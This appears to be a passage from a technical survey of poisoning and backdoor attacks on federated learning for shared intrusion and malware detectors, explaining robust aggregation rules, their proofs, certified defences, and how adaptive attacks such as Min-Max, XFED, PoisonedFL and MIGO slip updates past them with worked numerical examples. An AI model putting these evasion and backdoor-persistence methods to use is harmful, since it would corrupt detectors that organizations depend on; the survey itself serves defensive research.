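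Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that label flipping failed, because a large drop in accuracy is easy to notice and the other cases had a low attack success rate. But they calculated this rate by flipping all the test labels and measuring accuracy again. With two classes, the result is close to 100% minus the ordinary accuracy, so it adds almost no information. An attacker who wants to leave the members without a usable detector would also succeed by reducing accuracy to 4%, even if the members noticed, at least until they restored an older model.

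This experiment seems too weak to show either that 840 bad labels can destroy a federated detector or that a federation can safely ignore them.

### One poisoned site in three

Muallem and colleagues used CICIDS2017, a public dataset of benign traffic and 15 categories of attack. Each of three clients trained a random forest, a set of many decision trees that vote on each connection. One client flipped randomly chosen labels in its data, at rates of 0%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

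| Labels flipped at one site | Accuracy of that site's own model | Accuracy of the shared detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The shared detector held up because the coordinator combined the three forests into one forest of 300 trees, where the 200 honest trees outvoted the attacker's 100. The paper's text makes clear that nothing was averaged, although a caption calls the method federated averaging. Muallem and colleagues expect that averaging parameters would let the poison spread to the honest clients, and plan to test this. BRFID therefore provides little evidence about most federated detectors, although it suggests that voting is a sensible design where the honest sites are in the majority and each has enough examples to learn from.

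With 20% of its labels wrong, the attacking site's own model was almost as accurate as before, since most examples of each kind of traffic still had the right label. Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels is therefore an inefficient attack, even before any honest site corrects it. At 60%, most examples have the wrong label, so a model trained on them should be wrong more often than right. Its accuracy of 84.33% is surprisingly high. The researchers don't explain this, but the flips may have been fewer or less evenly spread than their formula implies.

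Random flips also poorly represent a capable attacker, who would use a limited number of flips on the labels that influence the model most, or on a single class. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies an attacker who can change only a limited number of labels and nothing else, and compares targeted with untargeted flipping. Neither BRFID nor Nowroozi and colleagues tested flips concentrated on one type of attack, although Lavaur and colleagues found these the most harmful.

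### Losing a whole class at 99% accuracy

Even if they had, their measurements might not have shown it, because both studies reduced the labels to benign and malicious and reported mainly overall figures. The following invented test set of 100,000 connections shows how an attack can go unnoticed in such figures. The attacker has taught the detector to ignore data theft, and nothing else has changed.

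| Type of traffic | Connections | Errors of the clean detector | Errors of the poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Flooding | 15,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Port scans | 4,500 | 40 | 40 |
| Data theft | 500 | 10 | 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 300 | 790 |

Accuracy falls only from 99.70% to 99.21%, even though the detector now misses every case of data theft, probably the attack its owners care about most. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, falls slightly more, from 99.3% to 98.0%. Both figures count connections, and a flood produces many connections while a theft may need only a few.

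The average share of correct answers across the four types of traffic, with each type weighted equally, falls from 99.1% to 74.6%, which makes the loss obvious. This average is a better summary than accuracy for poisoning studies, but a table with one row per class is better still, because an average over 15 attack categories would again make the loss of one look small.

The choice of measure also affects detection. Muallem and colleagues suggest that a coordinator with its own test data could identify the attacker by the poor accuracy of its model, which would stand out once the attacker flips 40% or more of its labels. But a site that flipped only the data-theft labels would send a model that was about 99.2% accurate, and an honest site with unusual traffic could easily do worse.

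### One dataset cut into sites

Results also disagree because of the data. Lavaur et al., in *Constraint based Network Topology Generation for Evaluating Federated Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that public intrusion datasets typically come from one network with one collection point. To simulate a federation, researchers split such a dataset and treat each piece as a site, and the way they split it introduces biases.

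If researchers divide the records at random, every site gets roughly the same mix of attacks. The honest sites can then counteract the flipped labels, and the poisoning looks weaker than it would among real organizations. If researchers give each attack type to a single site, the poisoner may hold the only examples of a class, and flipping their labels is almost certain to succeed. BRFID used a split between these extremes, sending 60% of each attack type to one site, sharing out the rest, and ensuring that attacks made up at least 10% of every site's traffic. This is a reasonable compromise, but nobody knows how closely it matches the mix of attacks at three real companies, some of which may go for years without seeing a particular type.

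Sites created by splitting one dataset also have normal traffic that is too similar, as the simulated homes in the Mirai experiment did. This similarity makes flipped labels easier to outvote and to spot.

Public datasets can also be too easy. Muallem and colleagues cite earlier research which found that benchmarks tend to be cleaner and more stable than the networks where detectors are deployed. A clean accuracy of 99.96% suggests that attacks in CICIDS2017 look very different from normal traffic, which lets a model tolerate many wrong labels. Where attacks resemble normal traffic, the same number of flipped labels would probably do more damage. The traffic also dates from 2017, and a detector that does well on attacks from that year may have much less margin for error on current ones.

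Many of these differences could be noise. BRFID's results come from a single simulation, so its changes of 0.02 percentage points mean nothing by themselves, although the vote count is good evidence that the shared detector was stable. Nowroozi and colleagues' table has one value for each level of poisoning. A few repetitions with different random starting points would have shown whether 4% and 97% were both ordinary outcomes of the same settings. Results on backdoor attacks can also be hard to reproduce. When BackFed retested popular backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions, several performed worse than their original papers had reported.

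## How do robust aggregation rules work, and what do they guarantee?

Poisoned updates reach the global model when the coordinator averages them with the others, so the most direct defence is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule. Researchers have proved that training can still converge despite poisoned updates under several of these rules, but the proofs assume conditions that a federation of security teams may not meet, and they don't rule out backdoors.

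### One site can move a mean anywhere

Suppose seven sites each propose a change to one parameter of the detector. Five honest sites send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two attackers send −5 each. The honest average is 1.02, but the mean of all seven is −0.7, so the parameter moves the wrong way. If one attacker sends −5,000 instead, the mean is about −714.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that every weighted sum with fixed, nonzero weights has this flaw. Model replacement is the case where all the weights are equal. Lowering the weights of suspect sites doesn't help by itself, since an attacker with a tenth of the usual weight can send numbers ten times as large.

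Most robust rules also ignore the declared number of examples and count every site equally.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. If site *i* sends the update U_i, with the value U_ik for parameter *k*, the coordinator takes the middle value:

G_k = median(U_1k, ..., U_nk)

The median in the example is 0.9, and it is still 0.9 if the attackers send −5,000. If fewer than half of the sites are malicious, the median always lies within the range of the honest values.

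The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

G_k = Σ (remaining U_ik) / ((1 − 2β) · n)

Dropping two values at each end leaves 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.87. This also discards the honest 1.1 and 1.4, because the coordinator doesn't know which end the attackers chose. Unlike with the median, the coordinator also has to guess how many attackers there are. If it drops only one value at each end, one −5 remains and the average is −0.26.

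Both rules only require the coordinator to sort *n* numbers for each parameter. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues tested them on images of handwritten digits divided at random among 40 machines. Two machines swapped every label, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. This was a fairly easy test, because the honest machines had very similar data and the attackers did not adapt to the rule.

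Taking the median can keep a shared detector from learning about malware that only a minority of sites have encountered. If two of seven sites have encountered a malware family and the other five propose no change to the parameter that would catch it, the median change is zero and the two sites' updates to that parameter have no effect.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, judges each update as a whole by its distance from the others. The distance ‖U_i − U_j‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences over all parameters. If the coordinator expects at most *f* attackers among *n* sites, each update gets the score

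score(i) = Σ ‖U_i − U_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to U_i

and the update with the lowest score becomes the result. With seven sites and two attackers, that means three neighbours. The update 0.9 scores 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.09, just ahead of 1.0 with 0.11. Each −5 scores about 67, because its twin is a perfect neighbour but the next two are honest updates almost six units away. Krum therefore picks 0.9.

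Two colluding attackers can defeat a rule that simply chooses the update closest to all the others. One sends −50, and the other sends −7.48, which is then the mean of all seven updates. The mean always has the smallest total squared distance to the updates, so the coordinator would choose −7.48. Krum ignores each update's most distant peers, so sending −50 does not help the other attacker, and Krum still chooses 0.9.

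Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires n > 2f + 2, so tolerating two attackers (f = 2) takes at least seven sites (n = 7). The coordinator compares every pair of updates, so the running time is on the order of n² · (d + log n), where *d* is the number of parameters. Ten organizations make only 45 pairs, which take little computation. The 5,000 phones in a large cross-device round would make about 12.5 million pairs, and each comparison would involve millions of numbers.

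Another option is to find the tightest group of n − f updates and average it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, call this rule Brute and calculate that with 57 workers and 27 attackers, the search would take more than five months, even at a billion groups per second. With ten sites and three attackers, there are only 120 groups to check, so a small federation could run it. In the example, Brute finds the five honest updates and returns 1.02.

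Krum's main weakness in ordinary use is that it builds the new global model from a single site's update and discards the others. Multi-Krum averages the *m* updates with the best scores. In the example, it also returns 1.02 with *m* = 5.

Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee only for a slower version of Multi-Krum, which picks one update at a time and recomputes all the scores after removing it. They left open whether the guarantee holds when the coordinator computes the scores once and takes the best *m*, which is what Multi-Krum usually means in practice. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give what they describe as the first proof for this version. Practitioners had already preferred it to Krum for years because it did better in experiments.

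Their proof uses a number κ*, the worst case of the following ratio over all possible updates and all choices of which n − f sites are honest:

‖result − honest mean‖² / average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean

In the example the denominator is 0.054. Krum's 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.27, and the plain mean's −0.7 gives 55. The plain mean's ratio has no upper limit, so its κ* is infinite. Bareilles and colleagues also prove that no rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f). For a federation of ten, their formulas work out as follows:

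| Attackers among ten sites | Floor for any rule | Krum's κ* lies between | Multi-Krum's κ* (m = n − f) lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.80 and 6.6 | 0.50 and 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.0 and 7.8 | 1.3 and 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.3 and 10.2 | 3.0 and 7.8 |

The ratio uses squared distances, so a κ* of 2.6 means that one attacker can move the result away from the honest updates' mean by at most 1.6 times their typical spread. With three attackers, the limit is 2.8 times the spread. Multi-Krum has the lower upper bound in every row, but the ranges overlap, so these bounds alone don't prove that its worst case is better than Krum's.

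Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour than the original definition does, and their proof requires only an honest majority. The extra neighbour changes Krum's choice in the example from 0.9 to 1.0. The two updates are about equally good, but the change shows how arbitrary the choice of a single update can be.

### Bulyan

The distance between updates is a poor guide to which ones are malicious when a model has many parameters. Suppose two honest updates differ by about 0.01 in each of a million parameters. The distance between them is about 0.01 · √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker could submit an otherwise ordinary update with one parameter changed by 10, a thousand times the normal difference, and its distance from the others would hardly stand out.

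El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to close this gap. The coordinator first runs Krum or a similar rule repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. An update with one extreme value may be selected, but that value will be left out of the average for its parameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan reduces the attackers' leeway to the order of 1/√d, whereas under the earlier rules it grows at least as fast as √d.

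Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating two attackers takes at least eleven sites, and the example has only seven. If four more honest sites join, the worst case is that Bulyan selects the original seven updates, including both attackers'. Their median is 0.9. Bulyan then averages the three values closest to the median, which are 0.9, 1.0 and either 0.7 or 1.1, since those last two are equally far from it. The result is 0.87 or 1.0, and neither −5 is included in the average.

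Bulyan requires more honest sites than Krum, so a federation of ten can tolerate only one attacker under Bulyan, compared with three under Krum. Discarding honest updates also slows learning, but this loss can be modest. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) proves that the multi-Bulyan variant learns at (n − f)/n of the speed of plain averaging, or 82% with two attackers among eleven sites.

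### Norm clipping

Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens the long ones. The coordinator sets a limit *M* and averages

U_i / max(1, ‖U_i‖ / M)

An update no longer than *M* passes unchanged, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length *M*. With a limit of 1, the example becomes 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the mean is 0.37. The parameter now moves in the right direction, but only about a third as far as the unclipped honest updates alone would move it.

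Clipping takes little computation and doesn't require the coordinator to guess the number of attackers. But each attacker can still add up to *M*/*n* to the average in any direction, every round. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows *M* and keeps its updates just within that limit. It also considers adding a little random noise after clipping to mask what remains of the backdoor. This is much less noise than is normally needed for differential privacy, the formal method that limits how much any one participant can affect the result.

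The measured benefit of clipping and noise varies widely. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping limited three backdoors in models trained on Reddit comments to success rates of about 62%, 60% and 70%. Adding noise lowered the first two to 57% and 55%, while main-task accuracy fell from 20% to 17%. In another experiment in the paper, clipping and noise held the backdoor's success rate to 16% with almost no loss on the main task. Clipping with noise also failed against lightly poisoned Mirai traffic, because those updates were already of ordinary length.

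| Rule | Result in the example | Attackers tolerated among ten sites | Main work for the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.70 | 0 | Add up the updates |
| Median | 0.90 | 4 | Sort the values of each parameter |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | As many as it drops at each end, at most 4 | Sort the values of each parameter |
| Krum | 0.90 | 3 | Compare every pair of updates |
| Multi-Krum (m = n − f) | 1.02 | 4, by the 2026 proof | Compare every pair of updates |
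| Bulyan | Needs 11 sites | 1 | Repeat Krum, then sort each parameter |
| Clipping at 1 | 0.37 | No fixed number | Measure the length of each update |

### Root data, clusters and model inspection

All these rules are based on an update's size or how it compares with the others. Some later designs give the coordinator additional information.

In FLTrust, the coordinator has a small root dataset of examples that it has collected and checked itself. In each round it trains the global model on this data to get its own update, *U_0*. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and *U_0*, or zero if the cosine is negative. The coordinator then rescales every client's update to the length of *U_0* and averages them, weighted by trust score. An update in the same direction as *U_0* gets full weight, one at 60 degrees gets half, and one at 90 degrees or more gets none.

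If *U_0* is 1.0 in the example, the five honest updates point in the same direction as *U_0* and the two attackers' updates point in the opposite direction, so the attackers get no weight. After rescaling, every honest update is 1.0, and so is the result. With only one parameter, FLTrust returns *U_0*. In a real model, the clients' updates also affect the result because their directions differ.

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, because its reference doesn't come from the clients. But it does need root data that is clean and resembles what the federation is meant to learn. This is hard to satisfy for a malware detector, because members join to learn about attacks that nobody has collected in one place. If the root dataset has no examples of a malware family, *U_0* is little help in judging whether an update on that family is honest.

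Several of the researchers behind the Mirai experiment later helped design FLAME and DeepSight, two defences against backdoors. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FLAME as a combination of clustering, clipping and noise. The coordinator groups the updates by the angles between them and keeps only a group that includes more than half of the clients, which removes updates that point in an unusual direction. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length to limit unusually long ones. Finally, it adds random noise to the average, which is meant to blur any malicious influence that remains.

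In the example, the five honest updates form the majority group. The median length of all seven updates is 1.1, so clipping reduces 1.4 to 1.1, and the average before noise is added is 0.96. FLAME assumes that most clients are honest and that their updates point in roughly the same direction. It also assumes that a backdoor too small for the clustering and clipping to catch is weak enough for a tolerable amount of noise to erase.

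DeepSight tries to infer what each client trained on. The last layer of a classifier has one output per class, and training on examples of a class mostly changes the parameters that feed that class's output. The coordinator can therefore estimate from an update whether the client's data covered many classes or concentrated on a few. It also feeds random inputs to each client's model and compares the outputs with the global model's, which helps identify clients with similar training data. DeepSight groups similar clients, discards the groups in which many models appear to have been trained on suspiciously few classes, and clips the remaining updates.

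The underlying assumption is that an attacker who plants a backdoor trains mostly on examples of the class it wants the model to output. That is plausible for an image classifier with ten or a hundred classes. A detector with only two outputs, "benign" and "malicious", probably reveals much less about a site's data. An honest site whose traffic is nearly all benign would also train mostly on one class, so it could look like an attacker.

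Defences of this kind also require someone to choose thresholds, such as how similar two updates must be to be grouped together. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) note in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* that backdoor detection typically depends on such thresholds, and that the methods they discuss work reasonably well only against particular types of attack.

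### What the theorems promise

Most theorems about robust rules concern the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Each honest client sends an estimate of it, and the coordinator takes a small step the opposite way to reduce the loss. Blanchard and colleagues proved that training with Krum reaches a region where the gradient is small, so further training would change little. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), the goal is similarly to reach a critical point, where the gradient is zero, despite up to *f* attackers whose identities are unknown.

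Yin and colleagues have a stronger result for simpler models, whose loss curves upward in every direction from a single lowest point. Suppose each of *n* sites has *s* examples and a share α of the sites is malicious. With the trimmed mean, the parameters end up at a distance from the best possible ones of the order

α / √s + 1 / √(s · n)

and no rule can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is the ordinary error from having limited data. The first is the harm the attackers do, and it shrinks as the honest sites get more data because their updates then resemble one another more closely. For ten sites with 10,000 examples each and one attacker, the terms are 0.001 and about 0.003. So if the conditions hold, a single attacker does less harm than the limited amount of data does anyway. For neural networks, whose loss has many low points, Yin and colleagues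 prove only that training comes close to a critical point.

These results depend on the honest sites drawing their examples from the same distribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this assumption contradicts the purpose of federated learning, which is to combine data that differ. If the sites' distributions differ, more data at each site won't make their updates alike or reduce the attackers' leeway. The proofs for Krum and the trimmed mean also assume a fresh gradient at every step, but federated clients usually train for several passes before sending an update.

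The conditions can be strict even when the data are alike. Blanchard and colleagues require the true gradient to be longer than the typical spread of the honest updates multiplied by a factor that depends on *n* and *f*. For seven sites and two attackers, the factor is about 7.3. The spread in the example is 0.23, so the gradient would have to exceed 1.7, but the honest average is only 1.02. Krum's choice of 0.9 was good, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The gradient also shrinks during training, so the condition eventually fails in any real run, and attackers can then exploit the noise in the honest updates. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches an "almost flat" region, not a minimum.

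The guarantees also weaken as the number of parameters, *d*, grows. Yin and colleagues' proof for the median requires that α plus a term of at least roughly √(d/n) stay below one half. A detector with a million parameters would need millions of sites to satisfy this, so the theorem doesn't apply to any federation of companies. Their proof for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to *d*. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions about the honest gradients, the error of both rules can be √d times larger than the best achievable, which is 1,000 times larger for a million parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends both rules mainly for their simplicity, speed and good performance when there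 are few parameters.

The rules may still work in large models, and the experiments show that they often work well against crude attacks. But a vendor who calls a detector "provably robust" because it uses one of these rules is probably claiming more than the proof supports.

### Why a converged model can still have a backdoor

Even when every condition holds, the theorems cover only the loss on honest data. A backdoor acts on inputs that are rare or absent in that data, so models with and without one can have almost the same loss on it. Both can lie where that loss is nearly flat, so training that ends at either one satisfies the theorems.

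Attackers can exploit this, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose a parameter matters only for files that carry the attacker's trigger. The honest sites have no such files, so they send small random changes of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The two attackers each send 0.02, which is no larger than the largest honest change. The median and trimmed mean are now both 0.01, and Krum picks 0.02. After fifty similar rounds under the median, the parameter has moved by 0.5, and the honest sites have no data that would reverse the change. Each round's result stayed within the honest range, which is all that the rule guarantees.

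El Mhamdi and colleagues showed a related problem with untargeted attacks in 2018. A neural network's loss has many flat regions, some much worse than others, and a single attacker could steer training into a bad one under the aggregation rules of the time. This didn't contradict the rules' convergence proofs, because training still converged.

Fenaux and colleagues argue that any rule that lets the model learn has to accept updates that differ somewhat from the rest, so an attacker can always find a deviation small enough to pass. They report breaking 13 defences, including Krum and FLAME, with one to four malicious clients out of 20, although their attacker sees all the honest updates before sending its own. Earlier evaluations often used much weaker attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that the experiments behind the early Byzantine-tolerant rules had participants submit random or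 negated weights, which reasonably models a faulty machine but not someone planting a backdoor.

### Certified defences

For a given file, a certified defence guarantees that the detector would give the same verdict no matter what malicious clients sent, as long as there were no more than a certain number of them. This guarantee covers backdoors, including on files that carry a trigger.

The simplest construction trains several models on separate groups of clients and lets them vote. Suppose ten sites form five groups of two, and each group trains its own detector. A malicious site can corrupt only its own group's model, and so only one vote. If *a* models vote for the winning verdict and *b* for the other, the verdict is safe from *f* malicious sites as long as

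f < (a − b) / 2

A vote of 5 to 0 is therefore safe from two malicious sites, a vote of 4 to 1 from one, and a vote of 3 to 2 from none. In BRFID, the three-client experiment, a vote among decision trees protected the shared detector in much the same way.

Larger groups would give better models but fewer votes, so each attacker would control a larger share of the vote. Ten groups of one site each could withstand four attackers if all ten models would otherwise agree, but the sites would no longer be training jointly.

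In a large population, the coordinator can draw many random groups instead of dividing the clients once. The certificates are still small because one malicious client can spoil a group. If 10% of clients are malicious, a random group of six has about a 53% chance of containing none of them, and a group of seven has about a 48% chance. Each model can therefore learn from at most six clients if most models are to remain clean. The limit is 34 clients if 2% are malicious, and three if 20% are. These limits assume that all the clean models agree, so they are lower for files on which clean models disagree.

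Other certified defences clip the updates and add noise to the model's parameters, then take the majority verdict of many noisy copies. A change to the parameters that is small compared with the noise can't alter a clear majority. Guaranteeing this for larger changes requires more noise, which makes the detector less accurate.

A certificate guarantees that the verdict is stable, but the verdict can still be wrong. If only two of the ten sites have seen a malware family, at most two of the five models will recognize it, so the vote will label it benign by at least 3 to 2. If both sites are in the same group, the vote will be 4 to 1, and the defence will certify the wrong verdict against one malicious site.

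## Why do robust aggregation rules fail against an attacker who knows them?

Robust aggregation rules discard or weaken updates that lie far from the others, so an attacker who knows this keeps malicious updates close to the rest. Honest sites' updates always vary somewhat, and a malicious update will usually pass if it is no farther from the average than theirs are. Each malicious update does only a little harm, but the attacker can send another every round.

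### A lie inside the honest range

In the seven-site example, the honest sites sent 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02, and two attackers sent −5 each. The attackers could instead copy the lowest honest site and send 0.7 each.

| Rule | Result if the attackers send −5 | Result if they send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.70 | 0.93 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.87 |
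| Krum | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 5) | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Clipping at 1 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

The median and trimmed mean shift by the same amount as they did for −5, since the attackers take the two lowest places either way. Krum now picks 0.7, because the three identical updates are one another's nearest neighbours and score 0.04, compared with 0.09 for 0.9. Multi-Krum recovered the honest average under the crude attack, but now averages three copies of 0.7 with 0.9 and 1.0. Under this subtler attack, every robust rule in the table is further from the honest average than the plain mean is.

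In a model with many parameters, a single attacker can get Krum to select a malicious update. Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbors and builds the new global model from it alone. Suppose each honest update differs from the honest average by a distance of 1. These differences point in nearly unrelated directions, so two honest updates are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. An attacker with a good estimate of the honest average can submit an update that differs from it by only 0.9, in yet another direction. That update is about √(1 + 0.81) ≈ 1.35 from every honest update, closer than they are to each other, so Krum selects it.

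Small malicious changes also add up over many rounds if they all point in the same direction. For example, two of ten sites might be malicious, with every site's update differing from the honest average by 1. Under plain averaging, the eight honest differences mostly cancel, leaving noise of about √8 / 10 ≈ 0.28 in a random direction. The two attackers contribute 0.2 if they push in the same direction, which is less than the noise. Over 100 rounds, the noise grows to about 2.8, while the attackers' contribution grows to 20. This assumes that the honest differences are independent from round to round and that no honest data pull the model back, as with a malware family that no honest site has seen.

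### Attacks that exploit the spread

*A Little Is Enough*, by Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, made this weakness widely known in 2019. In the paper's attack, malicious sites use their own clean data to estimate the average and spread of honest updates, then shift each parameter from its average by the same small multiple of that parameter's spread. Some honest updates lie further from the average than the malicious ones, so a rule that removes outliers tends to remove honest sites first.

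Inner-product manipulation, from *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2020), relies on the fact that a result can be close to the honest average and still point the wrong way. This is easiest late in training, when the honest sites want little change on average but still disagree with one another. To see this, subtract 0.9 from every number in the example, so that the honest average is 0.12 and the attackers send −0.2. The median is then 0, the trimmed mean −0.03 and Krum's choice −0.2. The parameter stops improving under the median and gets worse under the other two rules. (The inner product of two updates is negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, hence the name.)

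Minghong Fang and colleagues (2020) designed attacks against specific aggregation rules. The attackers work out which way each parameter would move without their interference, then push it the other way as far as the rule allows. Against Krum, they look for the most harmful update that Krum would still select.

Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr showed in 2021 that an attack can work even if the attackers don't know the aggregation rule. Their Min-Max attack keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. In the example, those two updates are 0.7 and 1.4, which are 0.7 apart, so the attackers could send a value as low as 0.7.

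According to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), earlier attacks are weakened because malicious updates from different rounds partly cancel out. By the arithmetic above, two attackers who chose a random direction each round would move the model by about 2 over 100 rounds, instead of 20. The paper's attack, PoisonedFL, therefore keeps its updates consistent from round to round. The attacker sends them through fake clients, and the motivating experiment in the 2025 supplement had one fake client for every five genuine ones. Ten companies under contract would be unlikely to admit fake members, but a dishonest member could send equally consistent updates.

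An attacker can also learn from how the coordinator reacts. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), malicious clients use feedback from the aggregation process to adjust the balance in their training between doing harm and looking honest. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 47.07% against nine robust rules on two datasets.

### Attackers that never communicate

Most early attacks require the malicious clients to share information and send nearly identical updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan consider this unrealistic in *XFED* (2026). Earlier attacks typically needed about 20% of the clients, which would mean coordinating 200,000 devices out of a million without anyone noticing.

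Each XFED attacker works alone. It trains normally, then shifts its update in the opposite direction. It chooses a shift that the aggregation rule will probably accept by looking at how much the global model has changed from round to round, which every participant can see. The attackers still push in a similar direction, presumably because honest training would have moved them all in similar ways.

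Mouri and colleagues tested XFED in eight settings. In one, a federation of 50 clients, ten of them malicious, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the stronger of XFED's two variants.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | A Little Is Enough | PoisonedFL |
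|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.5% | 76.5 | 72.2 | 22.1 | 38.9 | 62.4 |
| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 18.8 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 51.2 | 52.4 | 16.0 | 38.6 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 21.9 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 67.5 | not tested | 28.4 | 62.2 | 8.9 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.8 | not tested | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Under the plain mean, XFED reduced the classifier to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Under the trimmed mean, it did about as much damage as the attack of Fang and colleagues, which uses knowledge of the rule. FLAME, despite several layers of defence, did much worse than the simple median. PoisonedFL worked well against rules that treat each parameter separately but poorly against Multi-Krum and FLAME, which compare whole updates.

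The comparison with older attacks may be unreliable. Several results for those attacks are identical to the second decimal across two other settings, even though the baseline accuracies differ, which looks like a copying error.

FLTrust, which uses a small trusted "root" dataset, limited XFED's damage to between 2 and 9 points in all eight settings. Mouri and colleagues recommend it where such a dataset is available, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious. But FLTrust depends heavily on the root data. On customer purchase records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the root dataset's mix of classes became more skewed. Root data for a malware detector would probably be skewed too.

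XFED can also work with fewer attackers. On handwritten digits, 5% of the clients were enough to break FLAME and four other defences.

### Backdoors on inputs that honest sites lack

The figures for XFED concern untargeted attacks, which honest sites resist by training on the same kinds of data. Edge-case backdoors, introduced in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), avoid most of this resistance by targeting plausible inputs that are rare in the honest data. In the standard example, the attacker wants the model to classify a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane as a truck. Honest sites have many photographs of planes but few or none in that airline's colours, so their updates do little to correct the error.

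*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) describes MIGO, an attack that plants a backdoor in small steps over many rounds. It starts late in training, when honest updates have become small. It estimates their usual size from recent changes in the global model and keeps its own updates close to that size. If a defence inspects only certain parts of the model, such as the last layer, MIGO can copy those parts from a normally trained model and put the backdoor in the other layers.

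Neves tested MIGO against ten defences on CIFAR-10, with three malicious clients among the ten in each round and 300 rounds of attack. Under Krum, the attack success rate reached 100% for the Southwest planes and 94.2% for a more ordinary backdoor that made the model classify dogs as trucks. After the attackers had behaved honestly for the next 600 rounds, the rate was still 95.3% for the planes but only 16.7% for the dogs, which many honest clients had in their data. Under FLAME, the rate fell over the same period from 99.0% to 94.6% for the planes and from 88.6% to 13.1% for the dogs.

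The nearest equivalent for a shared detector is a rare malware family. If the result carries over, a backdoor for such a family could persist long after the attacker has left. The defences also helped the attacker by rejecting honest updates that would have corrected the model.

### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that much of this research exaggerates the danger to production systems. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning on phones. The paper focused on untargeted attacks and argued that simple defences that need little computation are enough when the share of compromised clients is realistic. Compromising 20% of clients is easy to simulate with 50 clients, but hardly anyone could do it with millions of phones.

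Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that even plain federated averaging is safe enough. Their evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because in nearly all their results they assume that 20% of clients are malicious, an assumption that Shejwalkar and colleagues question. Even the 5% that was enough for an attack on digit recognition would be 50,000 devices in a population of a million.

Neves tested a much smaller share of attackers, one malicious client among 1,000, without any defence. The coordinator selected that client in only about 15 of 1,000 rounds, yet the backdoors reached success rates of 79% to 97%. Each round had only ten participants, so the malicious client supplied a tenth of the updates whenever it took part. Its share would be far smaller in a production system that selects thousands of devices per round, so the result applies more to a small federation with an occasional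 attacker than to a large network of phones.

The argument about shares doesn't carry over to a federation of ten organizations, because the smallest share an attacker can hold there is 10%. The risk depends instead on how likely it is that at least one member is malicious or compromised. Suppose each participant independently has a 2% chance of being so. Among a million devices, the attacker would control about 2% of the updates in each round. Among ten organizations, there would be an 82% chance of no attacker and an 18% chance that attackers control at least a tenth of the updates in every round.

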